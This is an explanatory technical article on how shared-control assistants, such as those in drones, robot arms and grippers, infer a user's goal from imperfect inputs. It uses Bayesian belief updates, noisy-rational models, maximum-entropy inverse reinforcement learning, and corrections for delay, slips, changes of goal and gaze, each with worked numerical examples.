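# Inferring a user's intent from imperfect actions in shared control

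## Helping with a task the machine has not been told

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person's input and a machine's decisions together determine what a device does. Engineers have built it into wheelchairs, surgical tools, remote robots and robotic arms for disabled users. The machine's part, called the assistant, can often move the device more precisely than the person can, but it has no direct access to the person's goal.

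In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) asked pilots to land a drone on a small square pad with its camera pointing at a particular object in the room, such as a red chair or a door. The assistant could find the pad with little trouble, but the researchers had told only the pilot which object to face. The pilots struggled to aim the camera and hit the pad together within thirty seconds, seeing only through the drone's camera.

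Reddy's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), describes two general problems. Users act suboptimally because of cognitive biases, limited reaction time and other human factors. The machine may also have no machine-readable description of the task, so it must infer what the user wants from what the user does. Each problem makes the other harder to solve. An assistant that knew the task could overrule a clumsy command, and one whose user made no mistakes could simply obey. Without either advantage, the assistant has to treat each control input both as evidence of what the user wants and as a possible mistake.

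Operator error is a large practical problem even for experts. According to a review quoted by Reddy, operator errors were the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency.

### Why the user does not simply state the task

With four objects in the room, the pilot could press one of four buttons to pick a target, and the machine would have nothing to infer. Most tasks can't be reduced to a few buttons. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that goals often form a continuum, such as the exact spot on which to set an object down or the size of a bite of food. A drone pilot may likewise care about how a shot is framed, which can vary in endlessly many ways.

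Other goals are easier to recognise than to describe. A pilot can look at the picture after landing and see at once whether it is right, yet be unable to write down the rule behind that judgment. Engineers have trouble writing such rules too. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer can reward the car for bringing its speed closer to that of the traffic, but must also account for the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and then balance these factors against one another, largely by trial and error.

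Stating a goal aloud also takes longer than making a correction, and a person flying a drone corrects it continuously, basing each correction on the effect of the last. Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that collaboration suffers when users have to communicate their goals explicitly.

Some users can also give only limited input. In the feeding task that Javdani and colleagues studied, the joystick moved in two directions, so the user had to switch among three modes to control all of the robot arm's movements. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews devices that people control through electrical signals from muscles or the brain. Those signals are noisy, carry little information per second, and vary between people and within one person. For someone who depends on them, spelling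 out an instruction could take more effort than the task itself.

Assistants now understand ordinary language, so a pilot can describe a goal by saying "the red chair", provided they have words for it. This greatly helps users who can talk but cannot work a joystick. Language does not solve the problem of timing, or of specifying positions along a continuum, since saying "a little further left" is a slower way of making a joystick movement. People who cannot easily speak can also still give only limited input. Recent designs still use manual input. *SAPS* (2026) blends an operator's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and *Assistron* (2026) looks for the moments when the user's input should act on the robot directly. In *I See What You Want* (2026), the operator gives no instruction.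 A model infers the mission from the history of remote control and passes it to the robot in words.

### The basic terms, on one drone

Researchers usually write a task like the landing as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the drone's position, speed, angle, rate of turn and distance from the pad. An *action* is one command. The pilots in Reddy and colleagues' study had eighteen commands, which combined six kinds of movement (left, right, forward, back, down, hover) with a clockwise turn, a counterclockwise turn or no turn. Transition probabilities describe where each action is likely to take the drone.

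A *reward function* scores every state or action by how much the user wants it. In a simple case, a goal gives high reward to one outcome, such as a landing with the red chair in view. Reddy and colleagues split the reward into a part the assistant can compute by itself, such as a penalty for being far from the pad, and a part that depends on what the pilot privately wants. For the second part, the assistant receives only the pilot's verdict. To compare courses of action, one adds up the rewards along the way, often multiplying those *t* steps ahead by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less.

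A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The pilot's policy also depends on the goal, so π(a | s, g) is the probability that a pilot with goal *g* takes action *a* in state *s*.

Costs are often easier to count than rewards. The *cost-to-go* is the total cost still to come if one acts well from now on. Suppose that every second costs one point, that the drone is hovering over the pad and turns 30 degrees a second, and that the pilot wants a red chair 90 degrees away clockwise. Ignoring the descent, the cost-to-go is 3. Turning clockwise for a second lowers it to 2, and turning counterclockwise for a second raises it to 4. If the pilot instead wants a door 90 degrees away counterclockwise, the same two turns leave 4 and 2. The *action value*, Q, is the negative of the sum of the action's own cost and the cost-to-go after it. The one-second clockwise turn costs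 one point, so its Q is −3 if the goal is the chair and −5 if it is the door. Behaviour carries information about goals because the same action can save time for one goal and waste it for another.

Bayes' rule converts the information into a *belief*, the assistant's current probabilities over the user's possible goals:

new b(g) = π(a | s, g) × old b(g) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all goals)

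A machine might start by giving each of four objects a 25% probability of being the pilot's target. In this example, which uses invented numbers for the pilot, one who wants the red chair would turn clockwise 80% of the time, one who wants the gray chair 40%, and one who wants the white boards or the door 20%. After one clockwise turn, the probability is 50% for the red chair, 25% for the gray chair and 12.5% for each of the others. If the same percentages apply to a second clockwise turn, the red chair's probability rises to about 73%.

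The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the 80, 40 and 20 is hard because they amount to a theory of how this pilot behaves. A common theory is the noisy-rational model, in which the pilot is exponentially more likely to take better actions.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If a pilot stops the camera too far left as often as too far right, and by as much, the errors cancel and the average over many attempts settles on the intended object. But a pilot who always stops ten degrees too far left shifts the average by the same amount, and more attempts only make the assistant more confident in the wrong spot.

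The slips are random errors, while the ten degrees are a systematic error, a deviation from the best action that recurs in the same direction. Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on what one averages over. A pilot who reacts late overshoots in whatever direction the drone was turning. Over many flights, with as many approaches from the left as from the right, the overshoots would roughly cancel, but within one approach they all point the same way. The assistant often has only one flight in which to infer the goal, because the pilot may want a different object next time. Thirty seconds gives even random errors little time to average out.

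Systematic errors mislead the assistant when its user model leaves them out. The assistant could subtract the ten degrees if its model included them, but otherwise it will treat the error as intent, and Bayes' rule will not correct the mistake. Suppose the pilot in the example wants the door but has the turning controls backwards. After four clockwise turns, using the same invented percentages, the assistant would put the probability that the pilot wants the red chair at about 93%.

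Reddy's main objection to earlier methods is that they assumed users were noisy but close to optimal. When a bias breaks that assumption, the assistant infers the wrong goal and helps the user towards it. Reddy argues that designers can't simply model every bias, because cognitive scientists are still cataloguing them. Reddy's thesis instead assumes that people act sensibly given their own picture of the world, which may be wrong. A drone pilot, for example, may misjudge where the drone is or mispredict what the controls will do to it.

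### Where the problem came from

Reddy traces shared control back to a device that did no inference. Goertz (1953), in *Remote-control manipulator*, a patent dating back to a December 1949 application, described tongs that reached through or over a protective wall so that an experimenter could handle radioactive material from the other side. Cables, gears and tapes made the tongs duplicate the motions of the operator's hand, wrist and arm. Goertz objected that existing manipulators were clumsy and required extensive practice. The solution was to copy the operator's motions more accurately, but an accurate copy also reproduces the operator's mistakes. Reddy then follows the history through Ralph Mosher's Hardiman exoskeleton in 1968 and Marvin Minsky's call in 1980 for "telepresence", remote work that feels like being on the spot.

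*The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1992) proposed adding computer-generated guides, called virtual fixtures, to what an operator feels and hears while controlling a remote robot. A fixture guides the operator's movement much as a ruler helps a person draw a straight line, by pushing back on the hand or sounding a tone. Eight people wearing an upper-body exoskeleton used it to make a robot arm put pegs into holes, and fixtures that combined touch and sound raised their performance by as much as 70%. Fixtures work without a guess about the user's goal, but somebody has to decide where to put them, and Rosenberg's solution was to let operators build and place them themselves. That suits a person with both hands on a capable device, but Javdani and colleagues note that fixtures generally depend on an input with many independent directions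 of movement, which many disabled users don't have.

The idea of inferring a task from behaviour came from machine learning. In 1998, Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, which recovers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell had in mind models of humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify, and he also argued that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. For example, if the drone has heavier propellers, the old control movements may fail, but the user still wants to see the red chair.

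Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell also assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which is unlikely for a drone pilot under time pressure.

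Cognitive scientists had meanwhile been studying how people infer one another's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer has a model of how a sensible agent plans and inverts it with Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal. They showed people animations of an agent moving through a simple maze with several possible destinations. In their models, each step carried a penalty, √2 times as large for a diagonal step as for a straight one, and the agent usually, though not always, took the route with the lowest total penalty. Some models also allowed the goal to change along the way. People judged the goal while the agent was still moving in one experiment and in hindsight in another, and in a third they predicted what the agent would do next. The models matched people's judgments well, at least in these very simple worlds.

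That is encouraging for anyone building an assistant, since it suggests that a fairly simple calculation captures much of what a human helper does. But the agents in these models could only make accidental errors in their actions, not act on false beliefs about the maze, because Baker and colleagues set the agent's beliefs to match the real maze. The model therefore doesn't cover a pilot who misunderstands the controls, which is the case Reddy's thesis addresses.

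### The decisions a builder faces

A designer first decides what the assistant can treat as a goal. It could be one of a few objects, any camera angle, or a full reward function with trade-offs. A wider range of goals covers more of what users might want, but the assistant usually needs more evidence to tell the goals apart.

The builder next needs a user model that covers late reactions, slips, missing inputs and wrong ideas about the machine, or at least those that matter for the device. The rest of the design depends on how much the builder knows, and Reddy and colleagues distinguish several cases. If the builder knows both the possible goals and how users pursue them, Bayes' rule applies directly. If the builder knows the possible goals but has no model of behaviour, they can train a predictor on recordings of the user. If the builder knows neither, the assistant can learn from the user's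 commands and feedback at the end of each attempt, without explicitly identifying a goal.

A builder who plans to learn the user's errors or rewards from data can benefit from checking early whether the data is enough to distinguish them. A pilot who keeps turning clockwise may want something on that side or may have the controls backwards, and a recording of the turns is consistent with both explanations. Asking the pilot after the flight what the target was would show which is right.

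The assistant also has to decide how to act while several goals are still plausible. It can wait to help until one goal is probable enough, or it can take actions that serve them all, such as flying to the pad before it is clear where the camera should point.

The assistant can be tested with simulated pilots or real users. Simulated pilots are useful because the builder knows their exact flaws and because, as Reddy and colleagues remark, they do not run out of patience. Only tests with real users can show whether the builder guessed the right flaws, and whether people who land more often with the assistant also want to fly with it.

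## From actions to a belief about the goal

An assistant needs figures like the 80%, 40% and 20% in the drone example for every action in every state, which is far too many for a designer to pick by hand. The usual method derives them from costs. Suppose a robot gripper slides along a rail, with one cup four steps to its left and another four steps to its right. The user wants one of the cups and can press left, stay or right. The assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 that each cup is the goal.

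### The calculation, step by step

The designer first lists the possible goals, here the two cups. Users can often reach one goal in several ways, which don't have to count as separate goals. Javdani and colleagues treated each object as one goal and each hand position for grasping it as a "target", so a ball in one of their illustrations had sixteen targets. They pooled each object's targets so that the assistant could assign a high probability to the object without predicting the grip.

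The assistant then computes Q for each action and each goal. The costs-to-go after moving left, staying and moving right are 3, 4 and 5 if the user wants the left cup, and 5, 4 and 3 if the user wants the right cup. Each action in this example also carries a one-point penalty, which lowers all the Q values equally and so doesn't affect what follows.

The noisy-rational model turns these values into probabilities:

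π(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, a, g)) ÷ (the sum of exp(βQ) over all the actions)

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the user picks good actions. With β = 1 and the left cup as the goal, the three exponentials are e⁻³, e⁻⁴ and e⁻⁵, or about 0.050, 0.018 and 0.007. Dividing each by their sum gives the first column of probabilities below.

| Action | Probability if the user wants the left cup | Probability if the user wants the right cup |
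|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Stay | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Right | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Now the user presses left, left, right. The costs-to-go change as the gripper moves, but the same table applies to each press because a step towards a cup always lowers its cost-to-go by one point and a step away always raises it by one. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.09 ≈ 0.040 for the left cup and 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.67 ≈ 0.005 for the right. The equal priors cancel, so normalising by dividing each product by their sum gives a belief of 0.88 in the left cup.

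A quicker way to get the same answer is to track the odds on the left cup. Each left press multiplies them by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 when β = 1, and each right press divides them by the same amount. The second and third presses therefore cancel, and the belief returns to what it was after the first. Staying put doesn't change the odds, because it is equally likely under both goals.

Javdani and colleagues noticed that users moved quickly when far from an object and slowed down near it to align the hand. Their cost function therefore assigned a constant cost per step far from a target and a cost that fell as the hand got closer. As a result, lingering beside an object raised the probability that the user wanted it.

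Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the inputs are independent given the goal and the state. But a user who reacts late may push the wrong way for several updates, and the product then counts one mistake several times. Normalising is also a problem when the user wants something that isn't among the listed goals, because it still divides all the probability among them.

### Where the exponential comes from

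Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the exponential while modelling how taxi drivers choose routes. They could measure averages from recorded trips, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the same averages, and most favour some routes without support from the data. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is the most spread-out one that matches the averages.

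A short derivation shows why this produces an exponential. Suppose a designer knows only the average cost of a user's choices. The task is to maximise −Σ p log p while the probabilities add up to one and the average cost matches the observed figure. A standard method, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a weight to each of these two conditions. Call the weight on cost β. Setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

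log p = −β × cost + a constant

so p is proportional to exp(−β × cost). The value of β is whatever makes the average come out right, and a user whose choices cost little on average gets a large one.

This is a good argument for a designer who knows little about the user, but it doesn't show that people choose this way. If two mistakes are equally bad, the model makes them equally likely, even if one of them is pressing the button next to the correct one.

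Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole routes, so that routes with equal reward have equal probability. An assistant needs probabilities for single actions, and there are usually far too many routes to add up one by one. A backward calculation avoids the problem. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as follows, with β folded into the reward *r*:

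Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected V of the next state)

V(s) = log (the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all the actions)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The calculation starts at the last time step, where Q is the immediate reward, and works back to the present. Ordinary planning would set V to the Q of the best action. The logarithm of the sum is a "soft" maximum that also takes the other actions into account, so a state with several good actions has a higher V than a state with only one.

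An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows the difference. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then split. If the driver chooses at each junction using ordinary Q values, the two roads out of A look equally good and are each chosen 50% of the time. The two routes that share a road split its 50%, so each is taken 25% of the time. The soft calculation adds log 2 to the value of the shared road because two routes use it. The driver then takes that road two times in three, and each of the three routes is taken a third of the time.

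Ziebart and colleagues tested the two versions on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, against 77.3% for the model with ordinary Q values. The average log probability of the real routes, which matters because Bayes' rule uses probabilities, improved more clearly, from −7.91 to −6.85. They also used the model to infer where a driver was going from the first part of a trip. In one case, a driver heading west had made three eastern destinations very improbable. The choice between the remaining two depended mainly on the prior, which was based on how often drivers went to each.

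A drone in gusty wind may not go where the pilot sends it. Gleave and Toyer explain that the route formula goes wrong when outcomes are random in this way. It can make a risky shortcut look likely because the lucky outcome has a high reward, as if the user could choose that outcome. Their remedy is to maximise *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the user's choices, given what the user knows at the time. The backward calculation above already does this, because it averages over the possible next states before the user chooses again.

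A robot arm's positions and movements are continuous, so the soft calculation can't run through them all. Javdani and colleagues instead approximated the soft values with ordinary costs-to-go, as in the gripper example. This approximation and their simple cost function let the assistant update its belief and act on it fifty times a second.

### How far to trust the user's choices

With β = 3, the user in the model has a 95% chance of pressing towards the cup and about a 1 in 420 chance of pressing away from it. The same three presses (left, left, right) now produce a belief of 0.998 in the left cup instead of 0.88.

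At least one of those presses was a mistake whichever cup the user wants, and with β = 3 a mistake should almost never happen. The left-hand cup requires one mistake and the right-hand cup requires two. Bayes' rule only compares these two explanations, so the belief in the left-hand cup is very high even though the model fits the evidence badly. If the user's real β is 1, an assistant that assumes 3 will give odds of about 400 to 1 that it is right after such a sequence, but it will be wrong about one time in eight. The presses are themselves evidence that 3 is too high, since they are about 21 times as probable with β = 1 as with β = 3.

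Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when a designer gets β wrong. They simulated people who moved through small grid worlds, compared pairs of routes or stopped a robot partway, and used a program to infer which coloured squares the people liked. One version of the program assumed β = 1, and another used a β estimated beforehand from people whose preferences were already known. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the fixed version did considerably worse, while the fitted version did almost as well as one given the true value.

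Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and three short proofs help explain why. If a person always picks the best option, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the program assumes. Raising β concentrates the program's belief on fewer reward functions. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the gripper example, a user who wants the left cup presses right with probability 0.09 if β is 1 and 0.0024 if β is 3.

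Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise setting β too low rather than too high when there is no good estimate. In shared control, however, an assistant that learns too slowly may be no use. Suppose it waits for a belief of 0.95 before helping. With β = 1, it needs two more left presses than right ones. With β = 0.25, it needs six more, so the user, who reaches the cup in four presses, finishes before it helps.

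The effect of setting β = 1 by default depends on the units of Q, because only the product of β and Q enters the formula. Counting each step as ten points instead of one has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. A designer who leaves β out therefore still sets its effective value by choosing those units.

A better way is to ask the user to fetch a known cup several times and measure how often they press in the right direction. In the gripper example, about two correct presses in three would suggest a β near 1, and 95% would suggest a β near 3. Ghosal and colleagues tried this kind of calibration with seven people, on a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the program learned from people's movements, but made little difference when they only compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly. The study was small and concerned learning preferences, not helping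 someone steer. People may also behave differently when they pursue their own goal.

Fitting β can also partly compensate for a systematic error. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, who gave too little weight to later rewards, a fitted β worked better than the default. It didn't help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a model of the actual bias often did much better. A lower β makes the assistant treat every action as weaker evidence, but it doesn't account for the direction of the errors.

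A single value of β may be too crude even for one user. Moving the gripper across open space is easy, while lining it up with a handle is hard, so a wrong movement near the cup should count for less. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes making β a function of the state, computed from features such as those that determine the reward. The probability of a path then depends on the sum of β(s) × cost(s) along it. Because β and cost appear only as a product, one user's erratic behavior in some area could mean either that the user is clumsy there or that the user doesn't mind which way things go. To separate the two, Lerner suggests studying several people with the same task, so that they share one reward function and differ only in β. The proposal has very little evidence behind it so far. Lerner recovered the right parameters from simulated agents in a grid world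 but did not complete the planned experiments with human data.

### When the assistant confirms its own guess

A popular shortcut for inferring the user's goal uses only the gripper's starting and current positions to measure how much closer it has come to each goal. This works if the user did all the moving. In shared control, the assistant's decisions also affect the gripper's position, so the shortcut becomes unreliable.

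Suppose the user presses left once. The belief in the left cup rises to 0.88, and the assistant moves the gripper two more steps left. The gripper is now three steps closer to the left cup and three steps further from the right one. With β = 1, the shortcut gives a belief of 0.998, although the user has pressed only once. The assistant has treated its own movement as evidence for the guess that caused it, and the higher belief will make it push harder in the same direction.

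Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the user's inputs as evidence. At each moment the assistant calculates how probable the user's latest command would be under each goal, given the device's actual position. The assistant's own movements change that position but don't count as evidence. In the example, the belief stays at 0.88 until the user gives another command. If the assistant has wrongly guessed the left cup, each push to the right by the user counts fully against that guess.

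The remedy still assumes that users act as if the assistant weren't there. A user who trusts the assistant may let go of the joystick, and one who distrusts it may push further than necessary to get a response. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, cite their earlier finding that people explore how an assistant behaves and adjust their inputs to get what they want from it. These inputs still carry information about the goal, but they no longer follow the probabilities in the table.

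### When the user changes goals

The calculation so far assumes that the user wants the same cup throughout. On a longer rail, with the cups twenty steps away on either side, a user might press left ten times and then decide on the right cup. With β = 1, the ten presses have raised the odds on the left cup to about 485 million to one. Each press to the right divides the odds by 7.4, so it takes ten presses to return to even odds and an eleventh to favour the right cup. Meanwhile, the assistant may be helping the user towards the wrong cup.

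Aronson and Short describe this problem using control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. They treat the assistant as part of the machine that the user is operating. The assistant's internal state is the logarithm of its belief in each goal, and every input adds to that state. Apart from a rescaling that affects all goals equally, what has been added does not decay. Engineers call such a system a pure integrator, and a steady input makes its state grow without limit. The effort needed to switch goals is therefore proportional to the effort already spent on the old one.

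They propose multiplying the old state by a number *k* between 0 and 1 before adding each new input:

new log belief = k × old log belief + log π(a | s, g)

followed by normalising as usual. With k = 0.8, the old evidence loses a fifth of its weight at every step. After ten presses to the left, three to the right are then enough to tip the belief towards the right cup. Aronson and Short derive the remedy mathematically and leave it to later studies to find out whether users benefit.

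Another approach builds the change of mind into the model. If the user has a 5% chance of switching cups at each step, the assistant moves 5% of each cup's probability to the other before it takes in the next press:

b(left) before the press = 0.95 × old b(left) + 0.05 × old b(right)

Ten presses to the left now raise the belief in the left cup to about 0.99 and no further, because there is always some chance that the user has just switched goals. One press to the right then lowers it to 0.69 and a second lowers it to 0.22, so the assistant reverses its belief in two presses instead of eleven.

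Allowing the goal to change makes slips look like changes of mind. After left, left, right, the belief in the left cup is 0.64, compared with 0.88 when the goal can't change. The right switching rate depends on the task. Someone picking bites of food from a plate may change their mind often, while someone parking a wheelchair at a desk probably won't. A designer can estimate the rate by asking users after each attempt whether they kept to their first choice.

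Users may also switch goals because the assistant keeps pulling towards one cup and some people will accept that cup. Javdani and colleagues describe a method by Nikolaidis and colleagues for estimating, during the task, how willing each user is to give way. The method is more general than assuming a fixed goal, but the calculation becomes intractable when positions and movements are continuous.

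### Adding the user's gaze

A user's input reveals their goal only when different goals require different inputs. Aronson's doctoral thesis, *Control Input and Natural Gaze for Goal Prediction in Shared Control* (2022), shows that this is often less of a problem than it seems. If two objects both lie far ahead, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, the user begins by pushing forward. This reveals little about which object the user wants, but the assistant can push forward too without knowing. When the paths divide, the user has to steer towards one object, which reveals the goal just as the assistant needs to know it. Aronson proves a version of this for users who fit the noisy-rational model. As the loss from a wrong movement grows, the probability that the user's input fails to reveal the goal shrinks even faster, so the expected loss goes to zero.

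The argument fails when the user can't make the best movement. With a joystick that controls only two directions at a time, a user may have to finish moving forward before starting to move sideways. An assistant that knew the goal could do both at once, but it can't yet infer the goal from the joystick input. Longer tasks have the same problem. Someone who starts by heating water may be making tea or coffee, so the assistant can fetch a mug but can't yet choose what to put in it.

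Eye movements can reveal the goal earlier, since people often glance at an object before moving towards it. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, proposed a Bayesian filter that merges several non-verbal signals and lets the designer adjust the assumed rationality of the user. Aronson, like them, assumes that the joystick and the eyes provide independent evidence once the goal is known. With equal priors, the assistant multiplies the belief from the joystick by the belief from gaze for each goal and then normalises.

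If the joystick gives the left cup a probability of 0.88 and gaze gives it 0.92, the combined belief is 0.99. If gaze instead gives 0.92 to the *right* cup, the belief in the left cup falls to 0.39. A confident gaze model can therefore outweigh the joystick, which helps only if its confidence is justified. Aronson's gaze model was tested on recordings of people using a robot arm to pick up one of three pieces of food. It identified the correct piece 58% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Its final probability for the correct piece was at least 92% in half the recordings but averaged only 63%, so in many others it must have put most of its belief on a wrong piece. People looked mostly at the robot's hand, and some completed the task without ever looking at the food they wanted.

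Aronson then tried the combination in live control. Twelve people at home used a joystick to make a robot arm in the laboratory grasp one of two cups. They watched through a video link while a sensor tracked their eyes. The assistant inferred the goal from the joystick, from gaze, or from both. Gaze gave a stable prediction within the first twenty seconds in 21 of the 47 attempts that used both signals. Those 21 attempts were shorter and needed less joystick input than the attempts with the joystick alone, and the assistant began moving sideways towards a particular cup earlier. The prediction came too late to help in another nine attempts, and gaze gave no prediction in the remaining 17.

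Across all the attempts, adding gaze did not improve on the joystick alone. The benefit in the 21 good cases is plausible, because the earlier help appeared in just the direction where knowing the goal mattered. But Aronson sorted the attempts afterwards by people's eye movements, and people who looked straight at a cup may also have been surer of what they were doing.

Gaze alone was worse than either alternative. Attempts took longer, and participants felt less in control than with the joystick alone. If a user glanced at the wrong cup, the arm headed for it. The user then watched the arm and cup closely to prevent a collision, and the assistant counted this as further evidence that the user wanted that cup. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave up and took the cup the arm was heading for.

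This is another case of the self-confirmation trap. Counting only the user's signals doesn't prevent it, because the assistant's movement caused the user's glances. To interpret them correctly, the assistant would need a model in which people look at things they want to avoid as well as things they want to grasp, and are more likely to look at a cup they don't want when the arm moves towards it.

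## Delayed reactions, slips and limited controls

So far, the assistant on the rail has treated every press as if the user had just looked at the gripper, made a new choice and pressed the right button. Real users take time to react, may be watching delayed video, and sometimes press the wrong button. Their controls may also not allow the movement they want. All of these affect how probable an input is under each goal, so the user model has to include them.

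### How long a reaction takes

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Participants took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correcting for monitor and mouse delays. Noticing the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds, and starting the movement took the rest. Average times rose by about half a millisecond per year of age, mainly because movement slowed. An assistant that updates its belief fifty times a second, as Javdani and colleagues' did, makes about eleven updates before the average participant can respond to anything new.

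That is close to a lower limit, because these people had only one button and knew what was coming. Reactions slow when there are more options. *Information Theory and Cognition* describes Hick's law, which says that response time grows with log(M + 1), where M is the number of equally likely choices. Going from three choices to seven therefore adds as much time as going from one to three.

In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* (van 't Wout, 2017), 24 people pressed a particular key for each colour or shape. They were 101 milliseconds slower with six options than with four. About half of that gap remained for items that came up equally often and equally recently in both conditions. The gap also shrank with practice, from 137 milliseconds early in the session to 78 near the end. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*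 cites findings that the gap disappears in well-trained people, but van 't Wout cites an experiment in which it was still sizeable after 15,000 trials.

The kind of control probably matters too. In earlier experiments that van 't Wout reviews, extra options did not slow people down when they only had to reach towards a target. Pushing a joystick towards a cup is similar to reaching, whereas remembering which of many keys turns a drone clockwise is more like the experiment with colours and shapes.

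### Acting on an old picture

Remote control adds its own delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route while the software delayed their joystick commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Electrical recordings from the scalp changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. These thresholds are rough because the study had only ten participants and varied the delay in steps of 100 milliseconds.

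Delay can cause trouble even without a human in the loop. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated drives by an automatic lane-keeping program, which performed well until the video delay reached between 150 and 225 milliseconds, then quickly began to fail. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) recommends keeping the measured delay of the whole system below about 100 milliseconds and warns that a smoothing filter can add more than 200 milliseconds of lag even if it takes less than a millisecond to compute.

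An assistant that ignores delay can infer the wrong goal. Suppose there is another cup on the rail, four steps beyond the left one. The user wants the nearer cup but sees the gripper's position two steps late, so they press left twice after the gripper has reached that cup. If the assistant judges those presses by the gripper's current position, with β = 1, they favour the farther cup by about 23 to 1. If it uses the position the user saw, the presses favour neither cup, because both still appeared to be on the left. The assistant should therefore use the state the user saw as s in π(a | s, g), and also allow for the user's reaction time.

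People also adapt to delay in ways that can mislead an assistant. Chen and colleagues found that the drivers in their study slowed down as the delay grew, apparently to keep control. An assistant that treats lingering near an object as a sign of interest could wrongly infer that a user moving slowly out of caution is aiming for that object.

### One decision counted five times

A slow user also holds an action longer than a quick one would. Suppose that at each update the user repeats the last action with probability 0.85 and otherwise chooses afresh, with the same probabilities as before. Only the two original cups are on the rail, and they start with equal probability. The user presses left five times.

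If the assistant treats the presses as independent, each one multiplies the odds on the left cup by e² ≈ 7.39, as before. Five presses multiply the odds by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, raising its belief in the left cup to 0.99995.

Now let the model allow for repetition. The first press is a fresh decision, so it still multiplies the odds by 7.39. A later left press can come about in two ways, by repetition or by a fresh choice of left:

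P(left after left | g) = 0.85 + 0.15 × π(left | g)

This is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.665 ≈ 0.950 if the user wants the left cup, and 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.090 ≈ 0.864 if the user wants the right one. Each of the four later presses therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.950 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 1.10. The final odds are

7.39 × 1.10⁴ ≈ 10.8

and the belief is 10.8 ÷ 11.8 ≈ 0.92. On the logarithmic scale, the four repeats together add less than a fifth as much evidence as the first press.

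The difference matters most when the user corrects a mistake. If the sixth press is to the right, it can't be a repetition, so it counts in full and divides the odds by 7.39. The assistant's belief that the user wants the left cup falls to 0.59, compared with 0.9997 under the independent model, which gives it good reason to stop pulling left.

The repetition probability of 0.85 applies only to a particular update rate. At ten updates a second, it means the user makes a fresh choice every two-thirds of a second on average. At fifty updates a second, the same user's repetition probability would be about 0.97. A designer can estimate this probability by asking people to fetch a known cup and measuring how often they repeat a wrong press. A user who chose afresh each time would repeat the mistake 9% of the time, while the slow user in the example would do so 86% of the time. Runs of correct presses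 are less informative, because a quick user would produce many of them too.

People also find it easier to repeat an action than to change it. In van 't Wout's experiment, people responded about 190 milliseconds faster when the same item came up twice in a row and so required the same key. But a constant repetition probability is only a rough model of slowness, because it sometimes lets the user change direction immediately, which no real person can do. Reddy used a simulated slow pilot to test an assistant that learns to help without such a model.

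### When the wrong command comes out

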